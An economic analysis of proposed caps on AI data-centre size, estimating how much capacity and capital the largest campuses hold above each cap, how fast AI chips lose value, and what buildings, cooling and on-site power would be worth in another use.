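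At completion, the five largest planned sites would exceed the cap by a combined 4,533 megawatts. The total was 4,101 megawatts with the older figure for Hyperion. Prometheus would add 22 megawatts, and a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, might add about 430. Epoch AI lists the Shackelford campus's planned capacity as two gigawatts, which is probably facility power, because the same article lists the New Mexico site at 2.2 gigawatts.

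### Limits on processing speed

The published proposals that prohibit computing above a certain speed set much lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling of 10¹⁹ operations per second from *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and one of 10²⁰ from Anthony Aguirre. Both would also require licences at a hundredth of the speed they prohibit.

Dividing these limits by the speed of one H100 converts them into a number of chips. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers.

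| Limit (operations per second) | Effect | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (Aguirre) | prohibited above | 50,500 | 101,000 |
| 10¹⁹ (Miotti) | prohibited above | 5,050 | 10,100 |
| 10¹⁸ (Aguirre) | licence required above | 505 | 1,010 |
| 10¹⁷ (Miotti) | licence required above | 51 | 101 |

At today's five largest sites, 100,000 H100-equivalents use about 90 megawatts of IT power on average, and 10,000 use about 9. Even the higher limit is therefore closer to one 103-megawatt building at Abilene than to a gigawatt campus.

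Aguirre's limit is per model, so applying it to a whole site makes it stricter than Keep the Future Human proposes. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site would leave the five largest sites with 500,000 of their 4.85 million, excluding 90% of their capacity. If the law counted 8-bit operations, the cap would exclude 95%. The lower limit, 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, would exclude 99%.

Rehousing all the excluded chips would take about 44 new sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or about 480 sites of 10,000.

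The other 94 sites in Epoch AI's database, beyond the five largest, average 120 megawatts of IT power, so the higher of these limits would catch many of them and the lower one nearly all. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The missing sites would probably add little to the total under a one-gigawatt cap, since a campus that large is hard to overlook, but they could double it under a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

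### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates of the cost of a gigawatt run from $35 billion to $60 billion, partly because they don't all measure the same gigawatt.

Epoch AI currently uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and buildings, land and grid connections for $12 billion. Its 2025 figure, which still circulates, was $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. In a more recent model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI replaced older H100 servers with Nvidia's GB200 racks and updated several prices, and the estimated yearly cost of owning and running a megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million.

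The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, arrives at $41 billion, which looks close to Epoch AI's figure. But his gigawatt is facility power. He prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. Only 166.7 of the 200 megawatts reach the computing equipment, so the cost is:

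$8.2 billion ÷ 0.1667 gigawatts = $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power

That is $11 billion more than Epoch AI's figure. About $8 billion of the gap is in the computing equipment, where Van Nieuwerburgh assumes the newer GB300 racks. The rest is in buildings and power.

The lowest estimate is the research firm Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It is based on $5.9 million per GB200 rack, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for physical infrastructure. That implies about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or 169 kilowatts per rack. A GB200 rack uses considerably less than that, so Bernstein's gigawatt is probably facility power too. If so, its estimate amounts to between $42 billion and $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power, depending on the overhead.

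Later chips could raise the cost per gigawatt. Nvidia has estimated it at $50 billion to $60 billion, and Bernstein suggests the company was looking ahead to more expensive generations. Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates up to $47 billion for a gigawatt site using Vera Rubin, the generation after GB300. According to Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, this would include 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks would cost $32 billion, leaving about $15 billion for everything else.

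A Vera Rubin rack costs more than twice the roughly $4 million that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes for a GB300 rack, but it uses much more power, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. If Foxconn is also measuring facility power, its racks cost about 16% more per gigawatt than all the computing equipment in his estimate. Epoch AI found almost no trend in the cost of AI chips per watt and uses the same rate for every site, whatever its chips or opening date. That works reasonably well for sites already running, but the rate may be too low for campuses that will open in 2028 with newer chips.

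| Estimate | Published cost per GW | Power measured | Chips | Computing equipment / other | Cost per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $38bn | IT | GB200 | $26bn / $12bn | $38bn |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41bn | facility | GB300 | $28bn / $13bn | $49bn |
| Bernstein | $35bn | probably facility | GB200 | $20bn / $15bn | $42–49bn |
| Foxconn | up to $47bn | not stated | Vera Rubin | $32bn / $15bn | $47bn, or $56bn if facility power at a ratio of 1.2 |
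| Nvidia | $50–60bn | not stated | later generations | not stated | unclear |

The estimates also include different things. Broadcom and AMD, which also design AI chips, give figures of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt for what they could sell to a site, which is much less than the cost of building it. Epoch AI's model assumes that all electricity comes from the grid, so it leaves out the cost of on-site generation, which is substantial for several of the largest campuses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) describes a site with up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, whose cost would be added to the $66.3 billion in the table.

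Bernstein gives the most detailed cost breakdown. Accelerators account for 39% of the total, networking for about 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems for nearly a third. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers for 5% and backup power supplies for 4%. About 29% of the total is Nvidia's gross profit, so an owner paid well above the cost of the labour and materials used in the site.

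### The capital above each cap

A reasonable range for the original cost of a gigawatt of IT power already in operation is $38 billion (Epoch AI's estimate) to $49 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh's). Multiplying that range by the number of gigawatts above each cap gives the original cost of the excess capacity.

| Cap on each site | Sites counted | IT power above the cap | Cost at $38bn per GW | Cost at $49bn per GW |
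|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of IT power | all, now | 283 MW | $11bn | $14bn |
| 1 GW of facility power | all, now | 845 MW | $32bn | $41bn |
| 500 MW of IT power | five largest, now | 1,919 MW | $73bn | $94bn |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | five largest, now | 3,956 MW | $150bn | $194bn |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | five largest, now | 4,373 MW | $166bn | $214bn |
| 1 GW of IT power | sites in the first table, end of 2028 | 3,608 MW | $137bn | $177bn |
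| 1 GW of IT power | five largest planned, at completion | 4,533 MW | $172bn | $222bn |

The amount of capital above the cap depends much more on the choice of cap than on the choice of cost estimate. Using Van Nieuwerburgh's figure instead of Epoch AI's raises it by 29%, while lowering the cap from one gigawatt to 100,000 H100-equivalents multiplies it by 14. Uncertainty about site sizes also has a large effect near the threshold. With a one-gigawatt cap, the capacity above it could be anywhere from 0 to 1,350 megawatts, which corresponds to $0 to $66 billion.

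The bottom two rows depend on plans. Nvidia's highest figure, $60 billion per gigawatt, would raise the last row to $272 billion if it means per gigawatt of IT power. But owners who expected a cap could stop before installing the equipment, and most of that money would never be at risk.

The five largest sites account for only a fraction of the capital above the lowest cap, 10,000 H100-equivalents per site. At $38 billion per gigawatt, all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would have cost about $600 billion. The cap would leave each site with roughly ten megawatts, so well over $500 billion of that capital would be above it.

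These totals include a full share of the cost of buildings and cooling, which an owner slightly over the limit would probably keep using. At New Carlisle, the 37 megawatts above a one-gigawatt cap cost about $1.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, but only about $1 billion of that was for computing equipment.

### Announced, committed and spent money

Company announcements are a poor substitute for these estimates because they often leave out the chips, and the figures can change several times before a site opens. For a loss estimate, it helps to separate what a company has announced, what it has signed contracts to pay, and what it has already paid. A company can withdraw an announcement at little cost. Cancelling a contract usually costs something, though often less than the full price. Only money already paid, less any salvage value, is certain to be sunk.

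DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports a cost of $11 billion for New Carlisle, with 30 planned buildings and 2.2 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that the part now running cost $39.3 billion. The $11 billion is close to the roughly $12 billion that Epoch attributes to construction, so it probably leaves out most of the chips. Using it as the cost of the whole site would greatly understate the capital at risk.

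The announcements for Hyperion have changed the most. *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026) gives its cost as $10 billion in December 2024, $27 billion by October 2025 and more than $50 billion in July 2026. Meta also expanded the planned site from more than two gigawatts to five (Fortune, 2026), which accounts for part of the increase. But the announced cost per gigawatt also roughly doubled, from about $5 billion to $10 billion.

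Even $10 billion per gigawatt is far too little to include the chips. The state agency Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* specifies that the five gigawatts are IT capacity, so the announced sum is slightly less per gigawatt than Epoch AI's $12 billion for construction alone. With chips, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's rate, close to the projected total of more than $200 billion in The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. The $50 billion and $200 billion figures can therefore both be roughly right, if the first covers only construction and the second covers everything. Epoch AI's $78.2 billion is for a smaller site, the 2,064 megawatts that it expects by the end of 2029.

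The title of the state's announcement says that Meta "commits" the money, but a public pledge can be much weaker than a contract. A firmer figure comes from the joint venture Meta entered in October 2025 with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Fortune (2026) put the venture's total development costs at up to $27 billion, close to the $25 billion that 2,064 megawatts of construction would cost at Epoch AI's rate. The $27 billion is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how much the venture has paid so far.

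Epoch AI lists Hyperion's current capital cost as zero because nothing there is running. But satellite images from September showed three finished buildings and several more under roof, so the venture has clearly spent a great deal already. If a one-gigawatt cap took effect before any chips arrived, about half of the planned construction would be surplus. At $12 billion per gigawatt, that surplus would eventually cost about $13 billion, which is more than the cost, at Epoch AI's rate, of all the operating capacity now above the cap. An estimate based only on operating sites would leave out this surplus.

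Microsoft's announced spending at Fairwater Wisconsin is also less than the site has already required. Industrial Info Resources' *Microsoft to More Than Double Billions in Spending at Wisconsin Data Center* (2025) reported a $3.3 billion development and another $4 billion for a second complex, or $7.3 billion in total. Epoch AI estimates $14.0 billion for the first building alone, including chips, and $85.7 billion for the full site. Part of the difference is because Microsoft enlarged its plan after the announcements.

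Announced figures can also be too high. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* describes the New Mexico site as a $165 billion campus, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure of $66.3 billion. The $165 billion comes to $94 billion per gigawatt of IT power, far above any estimate for a single set of equipment. It might include the fuel cells, later expansion, or replacement chips during the 18-year lease that Oracle has reportedly signed. A cap today would not strand money for chips that Oracle might buy in the 2030s.

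Epoch AI's figures show the capital a site requires, not what its owner has paid so far. Each site's leases and loans determine who has already paid and who would absorb the loss under a cap.

### Compared with a year of capital spending

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from more than $400 billion in 2025. At the 2026 rate, the $11 billion to $14 billion of operating capacity above a one-gigawatt cap equals five or six days of their spending, and the capacity above a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents at the five largest sites equals about ten to thirteen weeks.

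The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the burden would be less widely shared than it may suggest. The companies in it also spend on things other than AI campuses, and they do not include SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 246 of the 283 megawatts now above a one-gigawatt cap, so it would account for $9 billion to $12 billion of the total. Amazon's site at New Carlisle would account for less than $2 billion.

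## How fast the chips lose value

The loss from a cap depends heavily on how quickly computing equipment loses value. Suppose the equipment above a cap cost $30 billion and is two years old when the cap takes effect. It would be worth $20 billion if it lost value evenly over a six-year life, as the owner's accounts might assume, but only $7.5 billion if it lost value as fast as personal computers once did. Evidence from chip rents points to a figure in between.

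### Three ways a chip's life can end

A chip may stop working, reach the end of the useful life its owner assumed in the accounts, or earn too little to cover the cost of its power and space. These events can happen years apart.

Few chips stop working within the period that matters for a cap. *Beware the Debt-Fuelled AI Boom* (Sridharan, 2026) states that chips used for training burn out in two or three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces a similar claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer. Cloud companies have kept chips running much longer. Microsoft retired Nvidia's V100 after eight years, and Google shut down its last P100 servers in September 2026 after about nine.

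The most quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times, equivalent to 9% of the chips a year. But a restart fixes most memory errors. On the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, technicians replaced only 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year, according to Zeoli. The H100 figure is rough because it comes from two replacements in under five months. At 0.82% a year, about 95% of the H100s would still work after six years.

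Each company makes its own assumption about a server's accounting life, spreads the server's cost over that many years, and subtracts a share from each year's profit. A longer life lowers the yearly charge and raises reported profit, but it doesn't change how much cash the company has spent. For $30 billion of equipment, the charge is $10 billion a year over three years or $5 billion a year over six.

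In the early 2020s, the largest chip buyers lengthened the useful lives they assume for their equipment, according to their annual reports. Most of these estimates cover servers in general, with no separate figure for AI chips.

| Company | Change in server life | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years, from July 2022 | operating profit $3.7bn higher in the first year |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years, from 2023 | depreciation $3.9bn lower in 2023 |
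| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years, from 2023 | small, because it bought most of its chips later |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years, from 2025 | depreciation about $2.9bn lower in 2025 (forecast) |
| Amazon | 6 to 5 years for some servers, from 2025 | operating profit about $0.7bn lower in 2025 (forecast) |

Amazon was the only one of the five to shorten a useful life, and it gave the fast pace of AI development as a reason. Sridharan links the change to a $920 million charge. According to Amazon's annual report, that charge was for equipment the company retired early, and the shorter life added a further cost.

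The third limit, when rent no longer covers running costs, can be many years away. Amazon's cloud business began renting out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020. Six years later it rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts the cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for space in a data centre. If the rent keeps falling at 18% a year, it will reach that cost in about six more years. At 30% a year, it would take a little over three.

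On a campus that is short of power, the cost of running an old chip includes what a newer one could earn with the same electricity, so an owner might remove an A100 that still makes money. This happens less often than one might expect, partly because many older buildings lack the power and liquid cooling that new racks need. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts running into 2029.

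### What rents show about value

Stranded value depends on economic depreciation, the fall in what equipment can earn or be sold for. Most of the evidence comes from rents, because used chips are seldom sold publicly. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that owners rarely move a rack once installed, and that the loan agreements of three chip-rental companies forbid them to sell servers in the ordinary course of business. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* concludes that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth.

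Asking prices are easier to find than sale prices. In July 2026, sellers listed single H100s without a server at $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Those listings put a rough ceiling on the price of a used H100, but they don't show what buyers paid.

The H100, which has the most useful rental history, rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. One-year contracts, which usually cost less per hour, fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, the spread of open models and a wave of newly funded AI companies.

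Zeoli uses these rents to estimate what one H100 earned. The buyer paid $40,000 in late 2023, including a share of the server and network, and rented the chip out 70% of the time. After running costs, the chip earned $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. Zeoli assumes it will earn about $12,000 a year for the next three years.

Discounted at 10%, those six years of earnings were worth about $78,000 at purchase. Two years later, the remaining four years were worth about $40,000, a fall of about 28% a year. The chip's book value on a six-year life would have been $26,700 by then. A cap at that point could therefore have cost the owner more than the book value, although no buyer would have paid much more for the used chip than for a comparable new one. The estimate also relies on hindsight, because the buyer could not have known in 2023 what later rents would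 be.

A chip's value usually falls faster than its rent because its running costs stay roughly the same. If a chip rents for $2.75 an hour and costs $0.40 to run, a 20% fall in rent cuts the margin from $2.35 to $1.80, or 23%. If a chip with the same running costs rents for $1, a 20% fall cuts the margin by a third. The chip also loses value each year because it has fewer years of earnings left.

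Long contracts give some indication of what the market expects next. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from the price-data company Ornn, compares the hourly prices of one-month and five-year contracts to derive the rent implied for the fourth and fifth years. Spreading the fall in rent over about four years gives a yearly rate.

| Chip | Announced | Rent in years 4 and 5, as a share of the one-month price | Implied fall per year |
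|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 2022 | 47% | 17% |
| H200 | 2023 | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 2024 | 31% | 25% |
| B300 | 2025 | 43% | 19% |

The oldest chip has the slowest expected decline, perhaps because it has already lost most of its premium. For the Blackwell chips (B200 and B300) that fill much of the newest campuses, the implied fall is 19 to 25% a year. These prices are Ornn's own estimates, and nobody has to trade at them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a rival index from Silicon Data showed in April 2026 that long contracts could cost more than on-demand rental, because some customers would pay extra to be sure of supply.

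Academic economists do not yet have an established estimate of how fast accelerators lose value, but they have studied other computers. In 2004 Mark Doms, Wendy Dunn, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used second-hand prices to show that personal computers lost about half their remaining value each year. Much of the loss came from the falling price of new computers. When new accelerators are scarce, that effect weakens or reverses, and old chips can gain value for a time.

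### The dispute over chip lives

The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argues that technology companies overstate their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do. According to Sridharan, he thinks a realistic life is two or three years. Jim Chanos, who also profits when share prices fall, made a similar argument about CoreWeave, which assumes its chips last six years. A Goldman Sachs analysis suggests that shortening the assumed life from five years to three would raise the industry's cumulative depreciation from $3 trillion to $4 trillion.

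Their case is mainly about obsolescence. Nvidia now releases new chips every year, and a customer has little reason to rent an old one at the old price if a new one does the same work more cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* cites a March 2025 joke by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, you "couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

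The usual reply is that old chips move to lighter work, such as running smaller models or jobs that can wait, and stay fully rented. Ornn's data support this for the A100. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though the number on offer grew by 13%, and the short-term rent rose by 20%. At full use, an A100 could run gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only a small part of its network at a time, for $0.12 per million tokens (fragments of text), compared with $0.27 on an H100. That comparison combines tests on different software, and the paper does not establish that open models caused the higher demand for A100s.

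The evidence so far favours the companies on economic life. An H100 bought in 2023 covered its cost within two years and was still earning well in its third, and six-year-old A100s rent for about three times their running cost. But the A100's record comes from a period of shortage, and far more of the newer chips will need a second use. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that companies would ship 16.3 million AI chips that year. Those chips will all need lighter work at the same time in the early 2030s, and nobody knows whether there will be enough of it.

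Burry has a better case on the timing of profits. In Zeoli's example, equal yearly depreciation takes 21% of the H100's net earnings in its first year and 56% in its sixth. While a company is expanding quickly, most of its chips are new, so its profits look better than they will once growth slows. Zeoli estimates the effect at about ten percentage points of margin.

A cap strands less if chips lose their value in three years than if they last as long as the companies assume. On the three-year schedule, two-year-old equipment that cost $30 billion would have only $10 billion of value left, and the owner would soon have had to replace it anyway.

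### Prices at the end of 2026

Chip rents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026 and then began to fall. By late November, B300 rents had fallen 24% from their October peak, H200 rents 16% and B200 rents about 9%, according to figures from Ornn's index of actual deals in Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, a rise that would more than cancel a year of depreciation at 30%.

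SpaceX, whose AI business owns the chips at Colossus 2, cut the rent on small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering those chips for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53.

JPMorgan expects chip shipments to reach 23.3 million in 2027, an increase of 43%. New American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres could also free some of those chips for customers elsewhere. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

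But one bad month does not prove that chips will soon be cheap. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported SpaceX's price cuts, still assumes a rental price of about $12 an hour for Nvidia's GB300 and thinks new Blackwell projects will earn good returns, according to the Chinese news service Cailianshe (2026). In the week to 28 November, the B200 recovered 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

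Price measures also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. An estimate of stranded value should use completed deals where possible and average prices over several months. Otherwise the result could change by a fifth depending on the week the analyst looked up the price.

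### Two depreciation formulas

The simplest formula is the one for a coal plant's unrecovered capital, which writes off an equal amount every year:

value after *t* years = original cost × (1 − *t* ÷ life)

The alternative assumes that the equipment loses the same percentage of its remaining value each year:

value after *t* years = original cost × (1 − yearly decline)^*t*

Consider $30 billion of equipment after two years. Assuming a five-year life, the first formula gives a value of $30 billion × (1 − 2/5), or $18 billion. Assuming a 30% yearly decline, the second gives $30 billion × 0.7², or $14.7 billion.

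| Age in years | Equal write-off, 5 years | Equal write-off, 6 years | 20% yearly decline | 30% yearly decline | 50% yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn |
| 1 | $24bn | $25bn | $24bn | $21bn | $15bn |
| 2 | $18bn | $20bn | $19.2bn | $14.7bn | $7.5bn |
| 3 | $12bn | $15bn | $15.4bn | $10.3bn | $3.8bn |
| 4 | $6bn | $10bn | $12.3bn | $7.2bn | $1.9bn |
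| 5 | $0 | $5bn | $9.8bn | $5.0bn | $0.9bn |

If the equipment loses 30% of its value each year, it is worth less than its book value under a five-year write-off for about the first three and a half years, and more after that. At five years, its book value would be zero, but it might still be worth $5 billion. A cap could therefore strand less than the book value at a new campus and more than the book value at an old one.

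A decline of 30% a year is a reasonable central assumption for new chips. It is close to the 28% derived from the H100's earnings and, as expected, a little faster than the fall in rents implied by Ornn's contract prices. A range of 20 to 50% would cover both a long shortage and a glut. A fixed percentage decline never brings the value to zero, so an analyst also has to check that rents still cover running costs.

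The assumed life also has a large effect on what a campus costs each year. Epoch AI converts the price of equipment into a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor, the fixed yearly payment that repays $1 with interest over the equipment's life:

capital recovery factor = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

Here *r* is the discount rate and *n* is the life in years. Epoch AI's factor for servers and networks is 0.24, so $26 billion of equipment costs about $6.2 billion a year. Buildings, electricity and everything else add about $2.3 billion, for a total of $8.5 billion.

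With a three-year equipment life the total rises to about $13 billion, and with a seven-year life it falls to about $7 billion. A 9% discount rate roughly reproduces both totals. At that rate the factor is 0.40 for three years and 0.20 for seven, so the equipment costs $10.3 billion or $5.2 billion a year.

A short chip life makes a campus much more expensive to keep at full capacity, but a cap would strand less of the equipment.

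### How a cap would change chip prices

So far these estimates take the price of chips as given, but a cap could change it. Rules on existing sites would lower the price by putting chips up for sale, while rules on manufacturing would raise it by making chips scarce. A chip running in a powered building is also worth more than one in storage, and a cap can widen that gap. If it removes chips from large sites before smaller ones have room for them, the price of uninstalled chips falls and the price of running chips rises.

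The price of a displaced chip is roughly:

value of the same chip running elsewhere − cost of moving it − earnings lost while idle − discount needed to find it a powered space

The last term could be the largest. The owner of a smaller site with limited power would rather fill it with new chips that do more work per watt, and will take older ones only if they are cheap enough to make up for their lower efficiency.

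How far prices move depends on how many chips the cap displaces. Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If it covers the same share of AI power, the world total is about 34 gigawatts. The 283 megawatts above a one-gigawatt cap are less than 1% of that, far smaller than ordinary changes in supply. Selling the displaced chips would barely affect the general price of chips, though each seller might still have to accept a discount.

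SpaceX's offer of H200s at a 23% reduction gives a rough idea of that discount. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the cluster is about a sixth of the roughly 320,000 H100-equivalents above a one-gigawatt cap. The reduction probably overstates the effect of one cluster returning to the market, since rents were already falling and the new tenant must wait until 2027. However, SpaceX did not have to move the chips, and having to do so could increase the discount. A 23% discount on equipment worth $14.7 billion would cost the owner $3.4 billion.

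A much lower cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site would displace almost four gigawatts of chips at the five largest campuses, or about 12% of the world's capacity. If the law allowed only a few months to comply, there would be nowhere to put most of them. Chicago Booth describes the same danger if several AI companies stop paying their leases and their chips all reach the market at once.

Rents on the chips still running would rise. If customers as a group kept spending the same amount on computing, a 12% cut in supply would raise rents by about 13%. The owners of complying sites would then gain about as much income as the owners of the closed capacity lost, and customers would get less computing for their money. Prices would return towards normal as companies built smaller sites.

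The discount would also depend on whether customers can use chips in small groups. Elon Musk said in November 2026 that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out large clusters. If he is right, displaced chips would end up in the cheaper part of the market. Under a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 4,000 B300s), every legal site would be in that part. A one-gigawatt cap would still allow clusters of a million H100-equivalents.

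A limit on new production would raise chip prices. If manufacturers had to hold 2027 shipments at the 2026 level, they would deliver 7 million fewer chips than JPMorgan expects, or 14% of all chips shipped from 2025 to 2027. The shortage of early 2026 raised rents even on A100s. Combined with a site cap, a production limit would also make displaced chips easier to sell, because smaller sites could not fill up with new ones. After a difficult period of moving the chips, the owner of a capped campus might lose very little on them, or even gain.

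These price increases can happen only if someone is still allowed to use the chips. If a law capped the world's total computing, or allowed large-scale computing only for a few approved purposes, displaced chips would have few legal buyers. Their price could fall close to the value of their parts, even if manufacturers made few new chips.

| Rule | Price of displaced chips | Rent of chips still running |
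|---|---|---|
| 1 GW per site, smaller sites free | discount for moving and delay | almost unchanged |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, within months | falls sharply until new sites open | rises, by perhaps 13% |
| The same cap, after several years' notice | small discount, since most chips will be old | little change |
| Site cap and a limit on new chips | falls at first, then rises | rises |
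| Limit on total computing | could fall close to scrap value | rises for the few permitted users |

A cap in only one country would have a weaker effect on prices, because owners could sell their chips to sites abroad. Export controls could block those sales. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so an American owner forced to sell would have fewer possible buyers abroad.

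## What buildings, cooling and on-site power plants are worth in another use

About a third of a campus's cost goes to land, buildings, electrical systems, cooling and sometimes a power plant, with the rest going to computing equipment. Most of these assets last far longer than chips, so after a few years they can make up most of the value that a cap puts at risk. The share of that value the owner would lose depends on what other uses each part has and whether it can be moved.

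### Cost, life and mobility of each part

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that housing one of Nvidia's $3 million GB200 racks costs another $1.51 million. At 120 kilowatts per rack, that comes to $12.6 million per megawatt of IT power, close to Epoch AI's $12 million. The estimate leaves out on-site power plants, so the last four rows of the table use other figures.

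| Part | Cost per MW | Usual life | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $1.0m | no limit | no |
| Building shell | $2.0m | 30–50 years | no |
| Electrical systems | $4.4m | 20–40 years | transformers, switchgear and generators yes, cabling rarely |
| Liquid cooling and ventilation | $3.2m | 15–20 years | chillers and pumps yes, pipework rarely |
| Other | $2.0m | varies | rarely |
| Substation and grid works | $2.0m | 30–40 years | transformers yes, the rest rarely |
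| Four-hour batteries | $1–1.5m | about 13 years | yes |
| Gas turbine plant | $1–3m | 25–30 years | turbines yes |
| Fuel cells | about $3m | 20 years, with new cell stacks every five or so | yes |

The substation figure comes from Van Nieuwerburgh, who allows $0.4 billion for grid works at a campus with 200 megawatts of facility power. That would be $2.4 million per megawatt of IT power. Some of this may overlap with the electrical systems in the row above, so adding the two rows could count the same transformers twice. The last three rows are rough market prices per megawatt of the equipment's own output. At $3 million per megawatt, the 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells planned for Stargate New Mexico would cost about $7 billion, on top of the $66.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the rest of the site.

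Data centers in the United States and Canada cost between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt to build, excluding chips, depending on location, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Land accounts for 7% of the total and the shell and sitework for 17%, much as in the table. Mechanical systems, which include cooling, take a larger share, at 22 to 33% of construction costs, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026).

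Facilities also last longer than investors assume. Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor of 0.13 for facilities, which implies a life of about 14 years at a 9% discount rate. A concrete shell or a transformer can last much longer than that. Epoch AI treats land separately because land does not wear out.

### How far each part depends on AI

Economists use the term asset specificity for the degree to which an asset's value depends on one use:

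specificity = 1 − (value in the best other use ÷ value in the present use)

Suppose a chiller is worth $100,000 to the campus and $60,000 to another buyer after the cost of removing and transporting it. Its specificity is 40%, so if a cap ended its present use, 40% of its remaining value would be stranded.

An asset can be specific because it is fixed to one place or because its design suits one task. Land cannot be moved, but many businesses can use it. The manifolds that distribute coolant inside a rack are easy to remove but useless without similar racks. The pipework of an AI hall is both fixed in place and designed for one task.

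| Part | Value lost if it can no longer serve AI |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines and diesel generators | 10–30% |
| Transformers, switchgear and batteries | 20–40% |
| Land with a grid connection | 0–50% |
| Fuel cells | 30–60% |
| Chillers and pumps | 40–70% |
| Building shell | 60–90% |
| Hall pipework, busbars and cabling | 90–100% |

These percentages are judgements, because nobody has yet broken up a gigawatt campus and sold the parts. The evidence is best for the top two rows. Used machines that can ship next month appeal to buyers because new ones take so long to arrive. According to CRE Daily, developers wait 60 to 100 weeks for a new generator, 68 to 113 for a pad-mounted transformer (housed in a ground-level metal cabinet), and 38 to 63 for medium-voltage switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that control the supply). *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*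 (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for large gas turbines at four to seven years.

Prices have risen too. Switchgear cost 60% more in early 2026 than in December 2021. If a four-year-old unit has 26 of its 30 years left, its replacement cost less wear is:

1.6 × 26/30 = 1.39 times its original price

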